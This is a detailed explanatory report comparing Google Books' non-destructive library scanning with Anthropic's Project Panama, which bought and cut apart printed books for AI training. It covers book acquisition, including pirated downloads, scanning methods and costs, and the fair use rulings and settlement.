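# Anthropic's Project Panama and Google Books compared

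## The two projects and the law they were judged under

Google Books is a free search engine for the text of printed books. Google built most of it by borrowing millions of volumes from research libraries, scanning them and returning them. Project Panama was the internal name for a scanning programme begun in 2024 by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. The company kept the files to itself and used some of them to train language models, the programs that produce Claude's text. Neither company got the authors' permission to scan. Authors sued both companies in the United States, and in both cases judges ruled that scanning the printed books was lawful, for partly different reasons.

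### A search engine and a private store

Google dates the project to 2002, when a small group inside the company started work. In October 2004 the founders announced a programme for publishers, who supplied their own titles, and in December they announced a separate one for libraries, the Library Project, which was the one challenged in court. Harvard, Michigan, Oxford, Stanford and the New York Public Library joined first. Google put their combined collections at more than 15 million volumes. By the time the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the project in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), Google had scanned more than 20 million books. Some were in copyright and some were not, and most were non-fiction and out of print. In 2019 Google gave a figure of more than 40 million books in over 400 languages, but that total includes books from publishers as well as libraries,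 so it overstates the size of the Library Project.

If a research library lent Google its copy of *The Feather Thief*, Kirk Wallace Johnson's non-fiction account of a natural history heist, Google would scan the pages, extract the text with software and add the words to an index. Anyone who then searched Google Books for "feathers" would get a list of the books that contain the word, including Johnson's, with the number of times it appears in each. They could also see up to three snippets from Johnson's book, each about an eighth of a page, which is enough to tell whether the book is worth finding. The results sometimes include a link to buy the book or the name of a library that holds it. When the judges examined the service in 2015, Google showed no advertising to people using the search function and took no payment when they followed the link to buy. Scholars could also use a tool, built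 on the same scans, that charts how often a word or phrase appears in print over the centuries.

Johnson was one of three authors who sued Anthropic. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California listed *The Feather Thief* among the books that Anthropic had bought and scanned after earlier downloading pirated copies. Anthropic turned each purchased book into a PDF with page images and machine-readable text, which it kept permanently in an internal "central library". Engineers then picked sets of books from the library for training, in which software processes enormous quantities of text and records how fragments of words tend to follow one another, until the resulting model can write new text. Anthropic wanted books because they are well written, and customers wanted Claude to write well. Nobody outside the company could search or open the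 file of Johnson's book.

The store was mainly for training, but Alsup did not accept that this was its only purpose. Employees described a general research library and planned to keep everything in it "forever", including books that would never be used to train a model. This became important when the case came to depend on the purpose of each copy.

Tom Turvey, whom Anthropic hired in February 2024, led the buying. He had previously run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. The number of books he and his team processed is less certain than Google's total. Alsup wrote only of "millions" of books and "many millions of dollars". Saueurs, in *Project Panama*, an article for Euronews, cites a scanning vendor that Anthropic had asked to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months. At the top of that range, Anthropic would have worked at twice the Library Project's average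 pace, though for a much shorter time.

### From the first libraries to the settlement

Most of what outsiders know about Project Panama comes from the lawsuit. Hershberger (2026), in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book*, reported the release of the court papers to the book trade on 28 January 2026. Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, relayed the *Washington Post* story that had broken the news a day earlier and had dated the unsealing to the previous week. Some later accounts, including Saueurs's, date the unsealing to late July. But Lieff Cabraser's *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), a statement by one of the law firms representing the authors, records that July was when a court gave final approval to the settlement of the case.

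| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | Google announces the Library Project with five libraries |
| 20 September 2005 | Authors sue Google |
| 22 March 2011 | A trial judge rejects a settlement that would have let Google do more with its scans and pay rights holders |
| 14 November 2013 | The trial court rules for Google |
| 16 October 2015 | The Second Circuit upholds that ruling (the Google decision) |
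| Early 2024 | Anthropic hires Turvey and steps up Project Panama |
| August 2024 | Three authors sue Anthropic |
| 23 June 2025 | Judge Alsup rules on fair use (the Bartz order) |
| January 2026 | The court unseals documents that describe Project Panama |
| 20 July 2026 | Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gives the settlement final approval |

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated downloads, and none of the money is a penalty for buying books and cutting them up. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The matter is not quite closed, because Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes several appeals against the approval.

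The two fair use rulings also differ in authority. The Second Circuit is an appeals court, and trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont have to follow its ruling. Alsup was a trial judge in California, so other judges may find his ruling persuasive but are free to disagree. The parties settled before any appeals court could review his fair use ruling. The U.S. Copyright Office's fair use index lists the outcome of *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* as "Fair use found" and that of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* as "Mixed Result", because Alsup would not excuse the piracy.

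### Copying a book and owning one

American copyright law gives an author several rights, and the one at stake in both lawsuits is the reproduction right. *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives only the copyright owner the right to reproduce a work in copies or authorise somebody else to do it. A person who scans *The Feather Thief* from cover to cover has made a copy, even if the file stays on a private computer. Copying can infringe even when it is only a step towards another product that is itself lawful, a rule that Alsup took from earlier appeals court decisions. So every scan Google or Anthropic made was a reproduction, and each company needed a legal excuse for it.

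Under the first sale rule, in section 109 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, anyone who owns a lawfully made copy of a book may sell it or otherwise dispose of it without asking the copyright owner. Ownership does not excuse copying the book, although people often assume it does. The Supreme Court illustrated the rule with a copy of the novel *Herzog* in *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc.* (2013). Similarly, a reader who has bought Johnson's *The Feather Thief* can lend it to a friend or sell it to a second-hand shop without his permission, and he earns nothing when the shop resells it. The reader can also shred it, since the congressional committee behind the provision wrote in its report that an owner may destroy a copy. Many of the books that Anthropic bought were used copies.

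The first-sale rule ends the author's control over what happens to a particular copy, but not the author's right to control reproduction. The same committee noted that the owner of a physical copy still cannot reproduce the work without consent. The rule protects only owners, so a university library could lend *The Feather Thief* to Google on whatever terms it liked, but Google, as the borrower, gained no right under this rule to sell or pulp the book. The copy must also be lawful, which excludes pirated files. First sale therefore explains how both companies could obtain paper books without the authors' permission and why Anthropic could throw its own away, but it does not justify the scanning.

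### Fair use and its four factors

Both companies defended their copying as fair use, the rule that some copying without permission is lawful. English and then American judges developed the idea over nearly three hundred years, and Congress wrote it into the copyright statute in 1976, as section 107. A judge weighs four factors together in each case rather than checking a list of permitted acts, and the copier has to prove that the balance favours it.

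The first factor is the purpose of the copying, including whether it was for profit. Under this factor judges ask whether a use is transformative. The Supreme Court gave that word its present importance in 1994, in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a dispute over a rap group's parody of a ballad. The justices asked whether the new work merely takes the place of the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose". The new purpose matters more than how much the text changes, and the clearest examples are commentary on a book and information about it. A critic who quotes a paragraph of *The Feather Thief* to argue with it makes a transformative use without changing a word. A director who turns the book into a feature film changes nearly everything but still needs permission, because an adaptation is a "derivative work" and the right to make those belongs to the copyright owner. The Second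 Circuit judges also counted converting a novel into an e-book among the standard examples of derivative works, which makes it harder to argue that a plain scan of a printed book is transformative.

Profit counts against a copier but seldom decides the case. Newspapers and book reviewers, for example, quote other people's work for money. The more transformative the purpose, the less a commercial motive counts, which mattered somewhat for Google and Anthropic because both are businesses.

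The second factor, the nature of the copied work, rarely settles a case. Judges protect fiction somewhat more strongly than factual work, and unpublished work more strongly than published work. Anyone may retell the facts of the heist in *The Feather Thief*, but copyright still protects Johnson's sentences.

The next factor is the amount taken, and the test is whether that amount was reasonable for the copier's purpose. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed only about 300 words of a book, because those words were the heart of it. Other courts have allowed people to copy whole works. A reviewer of Johnson's book can manage with a few paragraphs, but Google and Anthropic copied every page, and each had to persuade a court that its purpose justified copying that much.

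The last factor, which the Supreme Court has called the most important of the four, is harm to the market for the work. If people can read *The Feather Thief* free on a website, some of them will not buy it, and authors will have less reason to write. The amount taken matters partly because a longer extract is a better substitute for the book. Judges look above all at what the public can see, so a complete copy on a locked server may do less harm than a few chapters on an open web page.

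All of this applies to each use rather than to each company, so a judge may approve one use of a file and reject another. Alsup therefore required separate justifications for Anthropic's stored digital copy of *The Feather Thief* and for the further copies made for training. Google also put its scans to several uses, running a search index, displaying snippets and letting each library download digital copies of the books it had lent.

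### The usual contrast

Google gave the books back, and Anthropic threw them away. People who compare the two projects tend to summarize the difference this way, and they are right about what happened to the physical books. But they often take the summary to imply much more, and those implications need checking.

The sentence implies that Anthropic could just as well have chosen careful scanning. Whether it could depends on what each technique costs, how fast it runs and whether the company doing the scanning owned the books. Only the judges' reasoning can show whether the fate of the paper copies mattered in court, and in which direction, though a reader might assume that returning the books helped Google and destroying them hurt Anthropic. Bruggeman (2026), in *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?*, recalls that news of Project Panama made people think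 of *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about a state that burns books. It is less clear how much of their anger was about the paper and how much was about AI, secrecy or unpaid authors. Google spent ten years in court with authors even though it returned its books.

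## How each project got its books

Google borrowed the books for the Library Project, and Anthropic bought the ones it scanned in Project Panama. That difference explains much of what happened later, because only Google had lenders to satisfy. Before it bought books, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It turned to print after it began to worry about the legal risk.

### The Michigan agreement

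The University of Michigan was one of the first five libraries to join the Library Project. Its contract with Google, the *Cooperative Agreement*, later became an exhibit in the authors' lawsuits. The contract dates from 15 June 2005, according to the *Amendment to Cooperative Agreement* that revised it in 2009.

The library offered its printed books and journals, except for its special collections. Google chose from these, and the two sides agreed a timetable for each batch. Google did not have to scan any particular book and could turn one down because of its cost or condition. In practice, the plan was to scan nearly everything. The University Record's *Google/U-M project questions and answers* told the university's staff that Google would digitise all 7 million volumes in the collection. The 2009 amendment dropped the exception for special collections, though the library was still expected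 to hold back some books because of their size, condition or tight bindings.

The contract set no fee for the loan. Google paid for the scanning equipment, its own staff, transport and any space the university could not provide. Michigan paid for its project managers, the library staff who prepared books for Google, and the network capacity and storage for its own digital copy. It did not have to pay the people who ran the scanners or fetched and reshelved the books.

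Under the University of Michigan's 2005 contract with Google, library staff were to do any conservation work a book needed before lending it. Once Google accepted a book, it bore the risk of loss and had to insure against it. Any vehicle or storeroom Google used had to be reasonably clean, dry, cool and free of insects, and safe from fire and theft. Google had to return each book within three weeks of scanning it, unless the two sides agreed on a different period. The contract required only "commercially reasonable efforts" to minimise damage, which allowed for some wear. But if Google damaged a book through negligence, it had to pay for the restoration, which Michigan's conservators would do or supervise.

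Google could choose its scanning method, subject to any handling instructions from the library. But it had to return the books in good condition, so it could not cut off their spines. It could not have borrowed them on any other terms, though it may well have wanted to treat them gently anyway.

### What the library received

In return for lending the books, Michigan got its own digital copy. Google had to deliver the files within about a month of scanning. They consisted of the page images, the machine-readable text, the title and author, and enough information to put the pages in order. Between the two parties, Michigan owned this copy and Google owned the one it kept. Neither gained any rights in the books themselves.

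Michigan could use its files on its own website and share them with partner research libraries if they accepted limits at least as strict as its own. It had to block automated downloading and make reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from taking the files for commercial purposes or passing them on. Google could withhold a file it had decided not to use because of a dispute with somebody else. If such a dispute arose within three years of delivery and the book was in print and in copyright, Michigan had to destroy its digital copy.

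In the contract, Google also promised to defend the university, and pay any damages, if a copyright owner sued over the scanning or over Michigan's receipt of the files. Michigan accepted the legal risk of its own use of them. If Google made the scans searchable on the internet, it had to let the public search them at no direct cost. For in-copyright books, it could display only an excerpt that it reasonably believed to be fair use, unless it had the owner's permission or other legal authority.

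Under the 2009 amendment to its agreement with Michigan, Google would supply scans it had made elsewhere of books Michigan held, in addition to scans of Michigan's own copies. This would begin once Google had scanned five million works from Michigan's collection, or three million if the library was still cooperating fully. For books still in copyright, but not for those out of copyright, the provision depended on the settlement that the trial judge rejected in 2011.

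Twelve Midwestern universities joined Google Books together in June 2007, bringing the number of partner libraries to 25, by the University of Illinois News Bureau's count. Big Ten Academic Alliance's *Google Agreement*, a page by their consortium, says their limited means would not have allowed digitisation on this scale. It also says they wanted to preserve deteriorating nineteenth-century books in digital form.

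Publishers supplied other books to Google under a separate programme. Google had the rights holders' permission for these books, whereas for the library books it had asked only the libraries that owned the paper copies. A publisher sent a printed copy for scanning, or a digital file if it had one, and decided how much of the book people could browse, from a few sample pages to the whole text. Judge Denny Chin, who ruled for Google in 2013, found that the programme included about 2.5 million books in early 2012. Google at first shared advertising revenue with the publishers, but it stopped showing advertisements beside books in 2011. Publishers still had reason to take part, because people who found a book through a search might buy it.

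### Anthropic's pirated files

Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the Bartz order, describes the company's downloads of pirated books. In January or February 2021, Ben Mann, one of the founders, downloaded Books3, an online collection of 196,640 pirated books. The same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) notes that the files paired each book's text with a filename, which made it easy to rebuild the collection book by book. In June 2021, Mann downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library, Pirate Library Mirror.

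These figures include duplicate copies, so the number of different titles was smaller. Anthropic, for example, had four pirated copies of *The Feather Thief*, drawn from all three collections.

Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from many places but preferred to pirate them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". The exhibits in the case include an email about what it would cost to buy every book in LibGen.

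As Anthropic trained successive models, it became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate one. During the same period, it became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files.

### From licensing talks to bulk orders

Anthropic hired Turvey in February 2024 to find another source. He was to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little as possible of the slog Amodei had described. In spring 2024 he sent "an email or two" to major publishers asking about licensing their books for AI training, but according to Alsup he let the conversations lapse.

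How much this matters depends on whether licences were available. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements had he kept talking, and noted that another large technology company soon made such a deal with a major publisher. Anthropic (2025) argued in its motion for a fair use ruling that licensing was not practicable and that the market had failed. One of its comparisons used what it called a "wildly optimistic rate" of licensing.

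Neither side's evidence settles whether Anthropic could have licensed the books it wanted. One deal with one publisher does not show that a company could license millions of books, many of them out of print and some with owners who are hard to trace. An email or two is also too little evidence that licensing would have failed. Anthropic could have licensed books from willing owners and got the rest another way, much as Google ran a publisher programme alongside its library one. The record does show that Anthropic gave up on licensing early, before it found out what the publishers would charge.

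Turvey's team then wrote to major book distributors and retailers about buying print copies in bulk for the company's "research library". The millions of books it acquired this way included all nine titles by the three authors who sued. Anthropic therefore bought at least one printed copy of *The Feather Thief*, which it had already downloaded four times. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to a company spokesperson, Anthropic buys through regular commercial markets and none of its programmes acquires rare books.

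Some of the sellers can be identified from the exhibits. Judge Martínez-Olguín listed the exhibits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), where she decided which passages Anthropic could keep secret. They include a purchase agreement, an email to the Mexican bookseller Oceano, and a list of the "remaining currently available consumer inventory" of a supplier called "BWB", presumably Better World Books, a used-book company whose stock includes discarded library books. Slashdot's *How Anthropic Built Claude* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the documents, names Better World Books and the British used-book seller World of Books as suppliers and describes orders of tens of thousands of books at a time.

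The total cost is known only roughly. Alsup put it at "many millions" of dollars, and the summary on Slashdot at tens of millions. Martínez-Olguín let Anthropic black out the detailed volumes and prices for each source because they were commercially sensitive and some involved other companies' confidential information. But she ordered the release of an old figure for the company's computing costs, partly because it indicated how much money Anthropic had available and had not spent on books.

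The Bartz order does not indicate that Anthropic borrowed books from libraries. The company's lawyers mentioned borrowing only as something it could have done.

### Borrowing and buying compared

Google borrowed its books from libraries, so it did not have to buy them. Even at an assumed five dollars each, 20 million volumes would have cost $100 million, and many were not for sale. Google still paid for transport and insurance, gave each library a set of files, and took on the legal risk of scanning. Anthropic had to pay for every copy, but then owed the seller nothing more. Buying also cost far less per book than the piracy it replaced. In a later settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each pirated book covered.

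Google borrowed each book from a library for a limited time, under the library's rules, and promised to return it. Anthropic owned its copies and could store, resell or pulp them. This somewhat weakens the usual contrast between Google returning books and Anthropic destroying them, since nobody was waiting for Anthropic's copies. A fairer criticism of Anthropic is that, unlike Google, it could have kept its books or given them away if it had used a scanning method that left them intact.

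Anthropic might have struggled to borrow on Google's terms even if it had tried. Michigan received files it could use and a promise that the public could search for free, and it could stop sending new work if the scans kept falling below the agreed standard. Anthropic was building a private store that no outsider could search, so it would have had to offer a library something else. Internal documents that Hershberger reported show that it also wanted to keep the work quiet, which would have been awkward with a public university. Google's contract with Michigan was confidential, but it contained an exception for Michigan's freedom of information law. A used-book dealer did not need to know what the books were for.

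Google needed a library's consent to scan its books, while Anthropic needed only willing sellers. Libraries cooperated with Google's Library Project, but the authors who sued Google in 2005 had not.

Borrowing gave Google a better range of older books. Research libraries keep titles for decades after shops stop selling them, which is why most of Google's scans were of out-of-print books. Anthropic could buy only what somebody had in stock. The minutes of one of its acquisition meetings mention consumer non-fiction, textbooks and religion, which used-book warehouses hold in quantity. Although Anthropic talked of getting every book in the world, gaps mattered less to it than to Google. People who search Google Books for a particular title are badly served if Google never scanned it, whereas training a language model takes a very large amount of good writing, and Alsup found that one book was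 about as reasonable a choice as the next for that purpose.

Authors earned little from either method. When a shop sells a new copy of *The Feather Thief*, the publisher gets the wholesale price and Johnson, the author, usually earns a royalty. A used sale pays neither of them. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that if Alsup's ruling held, it would be "a great time to be a bulk retailer of used books". A library loan also pays the author nothing. In both cases somebody normally bought the copy new first, and the author was paid only for that sale.

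Anthropic tried to use this in its defense. At a hearing on 22 May 2025 its lawyers cited the Google decision, and Alsup asked them questions about the case, which Anthropic (2025) answered in a supplemental brief the next day. The company also argued that it had not necessarily owed the authors anything for its first copies, because it could have borrowed books from a library, as Google did, or bought them used, without the authors being paid. Alsup replied that Anthropic had done neither when it built its first collection, which it took from pirate sites. He did not dispute the point about money, which is fair, though limited. An author whose book Anthropic bought used was paid no less than one whose book Google borrowed, and an author whose book Anthropic bought new was paid slightly more. The number of authors who were paid more is unknown, because the public record does not give the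 split between new and used copies.

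## How the books were scanned

Google photographed bound library books, with a person turning every page. Anthropic's contractors cut the books apart and fed the loose sheets through scanners. Cutting is much faster, which made it an obvious choice for a company in a hurry, but Anthropic could have scanned its books intact by accepting a slower schedule or using a much larger workforce.

### Google's scanning stations

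Google said little about its equipment while it was scanning. One of the fullest accounts is James Somers's article for *The Atlantic*, which Longreads (2017) excerpted. Every weekday, trucks full of books arrived at Google's scanning centres. The centre that handled Stanford's library was a converted office building on the company's campus in Mountain View, California. Staff unloaded the books onto carts and wheeled them to a few dozen scanning stations that Google had designed and built.

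At each station, an operator laid the book in a motorised cradle that adjusted to the spine and held it in place. Four cameras pointed down at the book, two at each half. The operator turned the pages by hand and pressed a foot pedal to take the pictures. Somers put the speed at 1,000 pages an hour. Each set of pictures covered two facing pages, so the operator had to turn a page about every seven seconds. At that rate, a 300-page book would take 18 minutes.

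Other scanning projects suggest that this speed is high but believable. Motherboard reported that Internet Archive staff at the Wellcome Library in London, who also used foot pedals, each aimed for 800 pages an hour. Harvard Library's *Turning the Page* reports that librarians there scanned just over 7,000 pages a day on more than a dozen machines, fewer than a single Google station at full speed would have scanned in an eight-hour shift. However, Harvard's material included medieval manuscripts and rare books.

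Google preferred to hire people to turn the pages rather than buy machines that do it automatically. Design Observer quotes Dan Clancy, who was in charge of the scanning, as saying that automatic page-turners suit "a normal book" and that "there is no such thing as a normal book". Library books vary too much in size, dust and brittleness.

### Flattening a curved page

The pages of an open book curve down towards the groove where they meet. In a photograph, the lines of text bend with the paper, and the letters near the groove look squeezed. This was a problem for Google because it used optical character recognition (OCR) to get searchable text from the photographs. OCR software identifies letters by their shapes and works best on flat pages.

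Google's engineers had worked on straightening images of scanned pages before the company announced the Library Project in December 2004. *Detection of grooves in scanned images* (Lefevere and Saric, 2009), a patent Google applied for in September 2004, describes a way to measure the shape of the paper so that software can correct the image afterwards.

A projector shines infrared light through a mask, casting a maze-like pattern on the open pages. A stereo camera photographs the pattern through lenses a known distance apart. Each part of the maze appears in a slightly different position through each lens, and the shift is larger where the paper is closer to the camera. Software uses these shifts to build a three-dimensional map of the pages. Meanwhile, other cameras take ordinary high-resolution pictures of the text.

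The software next has to find the groove. It compares the height of each point on the map with the heights of the points immediately to its left and right:

score = (height on the right − height of the point) + (height on the left − height of the point)

Suppose a point is 20 millimetres above the platform and both its neighbours are at 23 millimetres. Its score is 3 + 3 = 6, so it lies in a dip. A point on a flat surface scores 0. A point at the top of a bulging page, at 30 millimetres with neighbours at 29, scores −2.

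A dent in the paper could also produce a high score, so the software looks for a whole line of high-scoring points. It can favour points near the middle of the picture, because operators normally centre the book. To reduce computation, it first checks widely spaced points, finds the best line and then searches around that line in finer detail. Once it has located the groove and worked out how each page curves, it can flatten the photographs and run OCR on them.

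Somers described a slightly different device, a laser rangefinder that laid a grid over the paper. Google may have changed its equipment over the years, or may not have built exactly what it patented. Either device would have let Google correct for the curve without pressing the book flat, which could have damaged the binding.

### Wear on the library books

Google promised the public that it could scan library books "without harming them in any way", and said on the same web page that it would refuse any book a library considered too fragile. Its instructions to staff, however, allowed for some damage. The *Book Criteria and Condition Evaluation Reference Guide For Non-Destructive Scanning*, a confidential draft from March 2008, sets out how much wear Google and each partner library would accept.

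A book had to open to 120 degrees to fit the cradle. Staff graded its binding from A to D and its pages from 1 to 4. To test for brittle paper, they folded the corner of a page one way and then the other to see whether it broke off. Google's minimum standard allowed books at grade 3, in which more than one page in 20 breaks or crumbles when turned, as long as the breaks do not reach the text. If pieces of the spine came off during scanning, staff had to tuck them inside the front cover before returning the book.

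Google drew up these limits with conservators from several of the libraries. Twelve of the fifteen partners in the guide accepted grade 3 for brittle pages, while the New York Public Library, the University of California and the Complutense University of Madrid were stricter. Harvard wanted Google to stop scanning a book with torn pages if any more of them tore, and Oxford did not allow the folding test on its books. "Non-destructive" therefore meant that the book stayed in one piece, but a library that lent old books on brittle paper had to expect some broken edges. The libraries had agreed to this damage, which was minor compared with losing the binding.

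### How Anthropic's contractors cut and scanned

Anthropic planned from the start to cut up its books. In an internal planning document quoted by Price, the company called Project Panama "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world". One of Anthropic's contractors described the method in a proposal that later became public through the lawsuit.

The contractor would begin by cutting off the spine. Futurism's *Low Quality Internet Speak* quotes the contractor's promise to "neatly cut" the books with a "hydraulic powered cutting machine". The blade of such a machine cuts through all the pages at once, and the operator has to cut far enough in to remove the glue or stitching without cutting off any words. According to the Bartz order, the contractors also cut the pages to size.

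The loose pages then went into what the proposal called "high speed, high quality, production level scanners". In a sheet-fed scanner, rollers pull the sheets past a sensor one after another, and most production models capture both sides at once. Because the sheets are loose and lie flat, the operator has no pages to turn and there is no curve to measure. The scans became the PDFs in Anthropic's central library. For softcover books, the PDFs included the front and back covers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Finally, a recycling company would collect the paper.

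404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (2026), an interview with an anonymous employee in Las Vegas, describes a similar operation at Amazon. Workers there checked barcodes to weed out duplicates before cutting. One person ran each cutting machine, sliding a book under a safety cover and pressing a button to bring down the blade. Pieces of cardboard separated the pages of different books on the carts. The employee counted 20 to 25 scanners and compared them to machines that count cash. After scanning, workers threw the pages into large boxes, where different books got mixed together. Anthropic's contractors followed the same basic steps but may have organised their work differently.

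Libraries sometimes cut up books as well. Harvard's preservation department will do it for other parts of the library, but only with signed authorisation and only if Harvard has not promised to keep the volume. Harvard Library's *Disbinding Library Volumes* warns that a book's margins may be too narrow or its paper too brittle for staff to rebind it. This hardly mattered to Anthropic, which did not plan to rebind its books.

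### The copies publishers sent to Google

Google kept the printed books that publishers sent in for scanning. When the publisher programme first opened widely, publishers had to send paper copies because Google did not yet accept electronic files, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google Print Opens Widely To Publishers*. Google's *Mail your books for scanning* warns publishers not to send irreplaceable copies because the company cannot return them.

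These instructions do not mention cutting off the bindings, but several rules would make sense if Google did. A book can be up to 11.7 inches in one dimension and any size in the other. This rule suits a sheet-fed scanner, which has a fixed width and can take a long sheet, but would be odd for a cradle. Google also warns that it may skip pages that are stuck together, which a person turning pages by hand would have a good chance of noticing. It may remove large foldouts, and it generally cannot scan board books or pages with unusual shapes, which would be hard to feed through rollers. The title of the 2008 guide is another hint, since Google would have had less reason to specify "non-destructive scanning" if it had only one method.

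Google probably cut up at least some of these books, though the evidence is circumstantial. Their number is unknown, since some titles in the programme came as digital files. Google now accepts printed copies only from publishers whose accounts predate August 2013 and asks the rest for PDF or EPUB files.

So Google gave books back only in the Library Project. If it did cut up the publishers' copies, it treated them much as Anthropic treated its books. But the publishers had chosen to send those copies, knowing they would not get them back.

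### Two million books in six months

Literary Hub quotes the contractor's proposal, which set a target of scanning 500,000 to two million books in six months. The number the contractors actually scanned is still secret.

If the average book has 300 pages, scanning two million books in six months means scanning 600 million pages in about 130 working days, or about 4.6 million a day. One of Google's stations, at 1,000 pages an hour, could scan 8,000 in an eight-hour shift. Anthropic's contractor would have needed about 577 of these stations, each with someone turning pages all day.

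A sheet-fed production scanner can take 100 sheets a minute, which is a fairly ordinary speed. Each sheet has two sides, so the machine captures 200 pages a minute, or 12,000 an hour.

| | Bound books, pages turned by hand | Loose sheets, fed by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per hour | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Pages per eight-hour shift | 8,000 | 96,000 |
| Machines needed for 500,000 books | about 144 | about 12 |
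| Machines needed for two million books | about 577 | about 48 |

Staff have to load the scanners and clear jams. If the scanners ran only half the time, the contractor would need 96 of them for two million books, still a sixth of the number of hand-operated stations. It would also have to cut about 15,400 books a day, or 32 a minute, which would take 32 cutting machines if one person at each machine cut a book a minute.

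Google never tried to work this fast in one place. With 36 stations, a centre like the one in Mountain View, working one shift a day, would have needed about eight years to scan two million books. Google scanned more than 20 million books by running several centres for a decade.

The costs are harder to compare. Somers's article, *Torching the Modern-Day Library of Alexandria*, estimates $400 million for Google's roughly 25 million books, or $16 each. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and cutting up millions of books, which could be anywhere from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars per book, including the purchase price. Nobody has published the scanning cost separately.

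At Google's average cost per book, scanning two million books without destroying them would have cost about $32 million. Anthropic could probably have afforded that, since it later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. The harder part would have been finding or building hundreds of scanning stations and hiring people to run them, all within six months. Over a few years, it could have used far fewer. Destructive scanning saved Anthropic a great deal of time and probably some money, but non-destructive scanning would also have been practical.

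### Mistakes in the scans

Google's faults are better known because anyone can look at the pages it displays. The most famous is the operator's finger, photographed while holding down a page. *Automatic operator-induced artifact detection in document images* (Lefevere, Poncin and Khaliq, 2011) is a patent on a way for software to detect hands and other body parts in a scan. An operator can also turn two pages at once and miss the pair between them. Google's processing was designed to separate text from its background, and it often spoiled illustrations.

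Scanning flat sheets keeps fingers and curved lines out of the images, which makes them cleaner for the OCR software. But two sheets can stick together in a sheet-fed scanner, which then misses two pages. A sheet can also go in crooked, or a speck of dirt on the sensor can leave a streak down page after page. If the cutter took off too much of the inner margin, the beginnings or ends of lines are missing. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how often any of this happened, because the files are private.

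In 2009, the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg complained that Google Books was full of wrong titles and dates, which made it unreliable for scholars tracing when a word came into use. Anthropic made its own catalogue of the books it bought, and the Bartz order mentions later efforts to improve the catalogue data so that researchers could find books more easily.

Bad scans, like missing titles, mattered more to Google than to Anthropic, because a finger in the image could cover the sentence somebody was searching for. Google could also fix them more easily, by asking the library for the book again. Once the recycler had taken the paper, Anthropic would have had to buy another copy.

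## What happened to the paper and the scans

Google returned the library books after scanning them, while a recycling company took the paper from the books Anthropic scanned. Google let the public search its scans, though most people cannot read most of them, and it gave the libraries copies. Anthropic kept its scans private.

### The books after scanning

Libraries reshelved the books Google returned and kept lending them. It is unclear how many came back from Google damaged. Google's 2008 staff guide set limits on wear but did not record how much there was.

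Libraries did not always keep the books that Google scanned and returned. Universities were already short of shelf space, and the scans gave them another reason to get rid of print. In 2011 Constance Malpas of OCLC, a library cooperative, published a study of how far universities could replace their own printed copies with a few shared print stores and the scans in HathiTrust, a digital repository run by research libraries. HathiTrust later set up a programme to make sure that libraries did not all discard the same book. Dozens of its members have promised to keep millions of printed volumes for 25 years.

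Some library discards go to used-book dealers, including Better World Books, which supplied Anthropic. Google could therefore have photographed and returned a book that Anthropic's contractors cut up years later. Nobody seems to have traced such a copy. But Cottrill Research's *This Is Troubling* summarises 404 Media's reporting on Amazon's scanning site in Las Vegas, and it includes library discards among the books workers cut up there.

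Less is known about where Anthropic's paper went. One contractor proposed sending it to a recycler, whose name is not public. A book that another company may have bought has been traced in more detail. The E-Sylum's *Consuming Mass Quantities... of Books* (2026) reprints an account by Scott Brown, a used and rare bookseller, of a colleague who hid a tracking device in a book before posting it to a bulk buyer. The book went to a warehouse in Wisconsin, then to Las Vegas, and finally to a paper plant in Mexicali, Mexico, whose products include toilet paper. The stop in Las Vegas suggests that the buyer was Amazon rather than Anthropic, but does not prove it.

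### What a scan leaves out

A good scan preserves a book's words and the look of its pages, but a printed copy also holds evidence of who owned it and how it was made. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), drawing on guidance from the International Federation of Library Associations, lists bookplates, owners' signatures, library stamps and booksellers' pencilled codes. Historians use such marks to work out who read a book and where it had been.

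A scan captures some of the evidence a printed book carries about its owners and how it was made. If an earlier owner had written objections in the margins of Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, they would appear in Anthropic's page images, but the OCR software would probably garble or omit them in the text used for training. A bookplate pasted inside a hard cover might not be in the file, because the Bartz order mentions cover scans only for softcover books. Ordinary scans don't record the stitching or the feel of the paper.

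Copies of the same book can also differ in their text. Publishers correct mistakes between printings, and printers working on hand presses often made corrections partway through a run, so some copies have an error that others lack. Anyone studying these changes has to compare several copies. A corrected reprint usually keeps the same ISBN, the number that identifies an edition. A company that buys one copy for each ISBN may therefore get either version and have no reason to look for the other.

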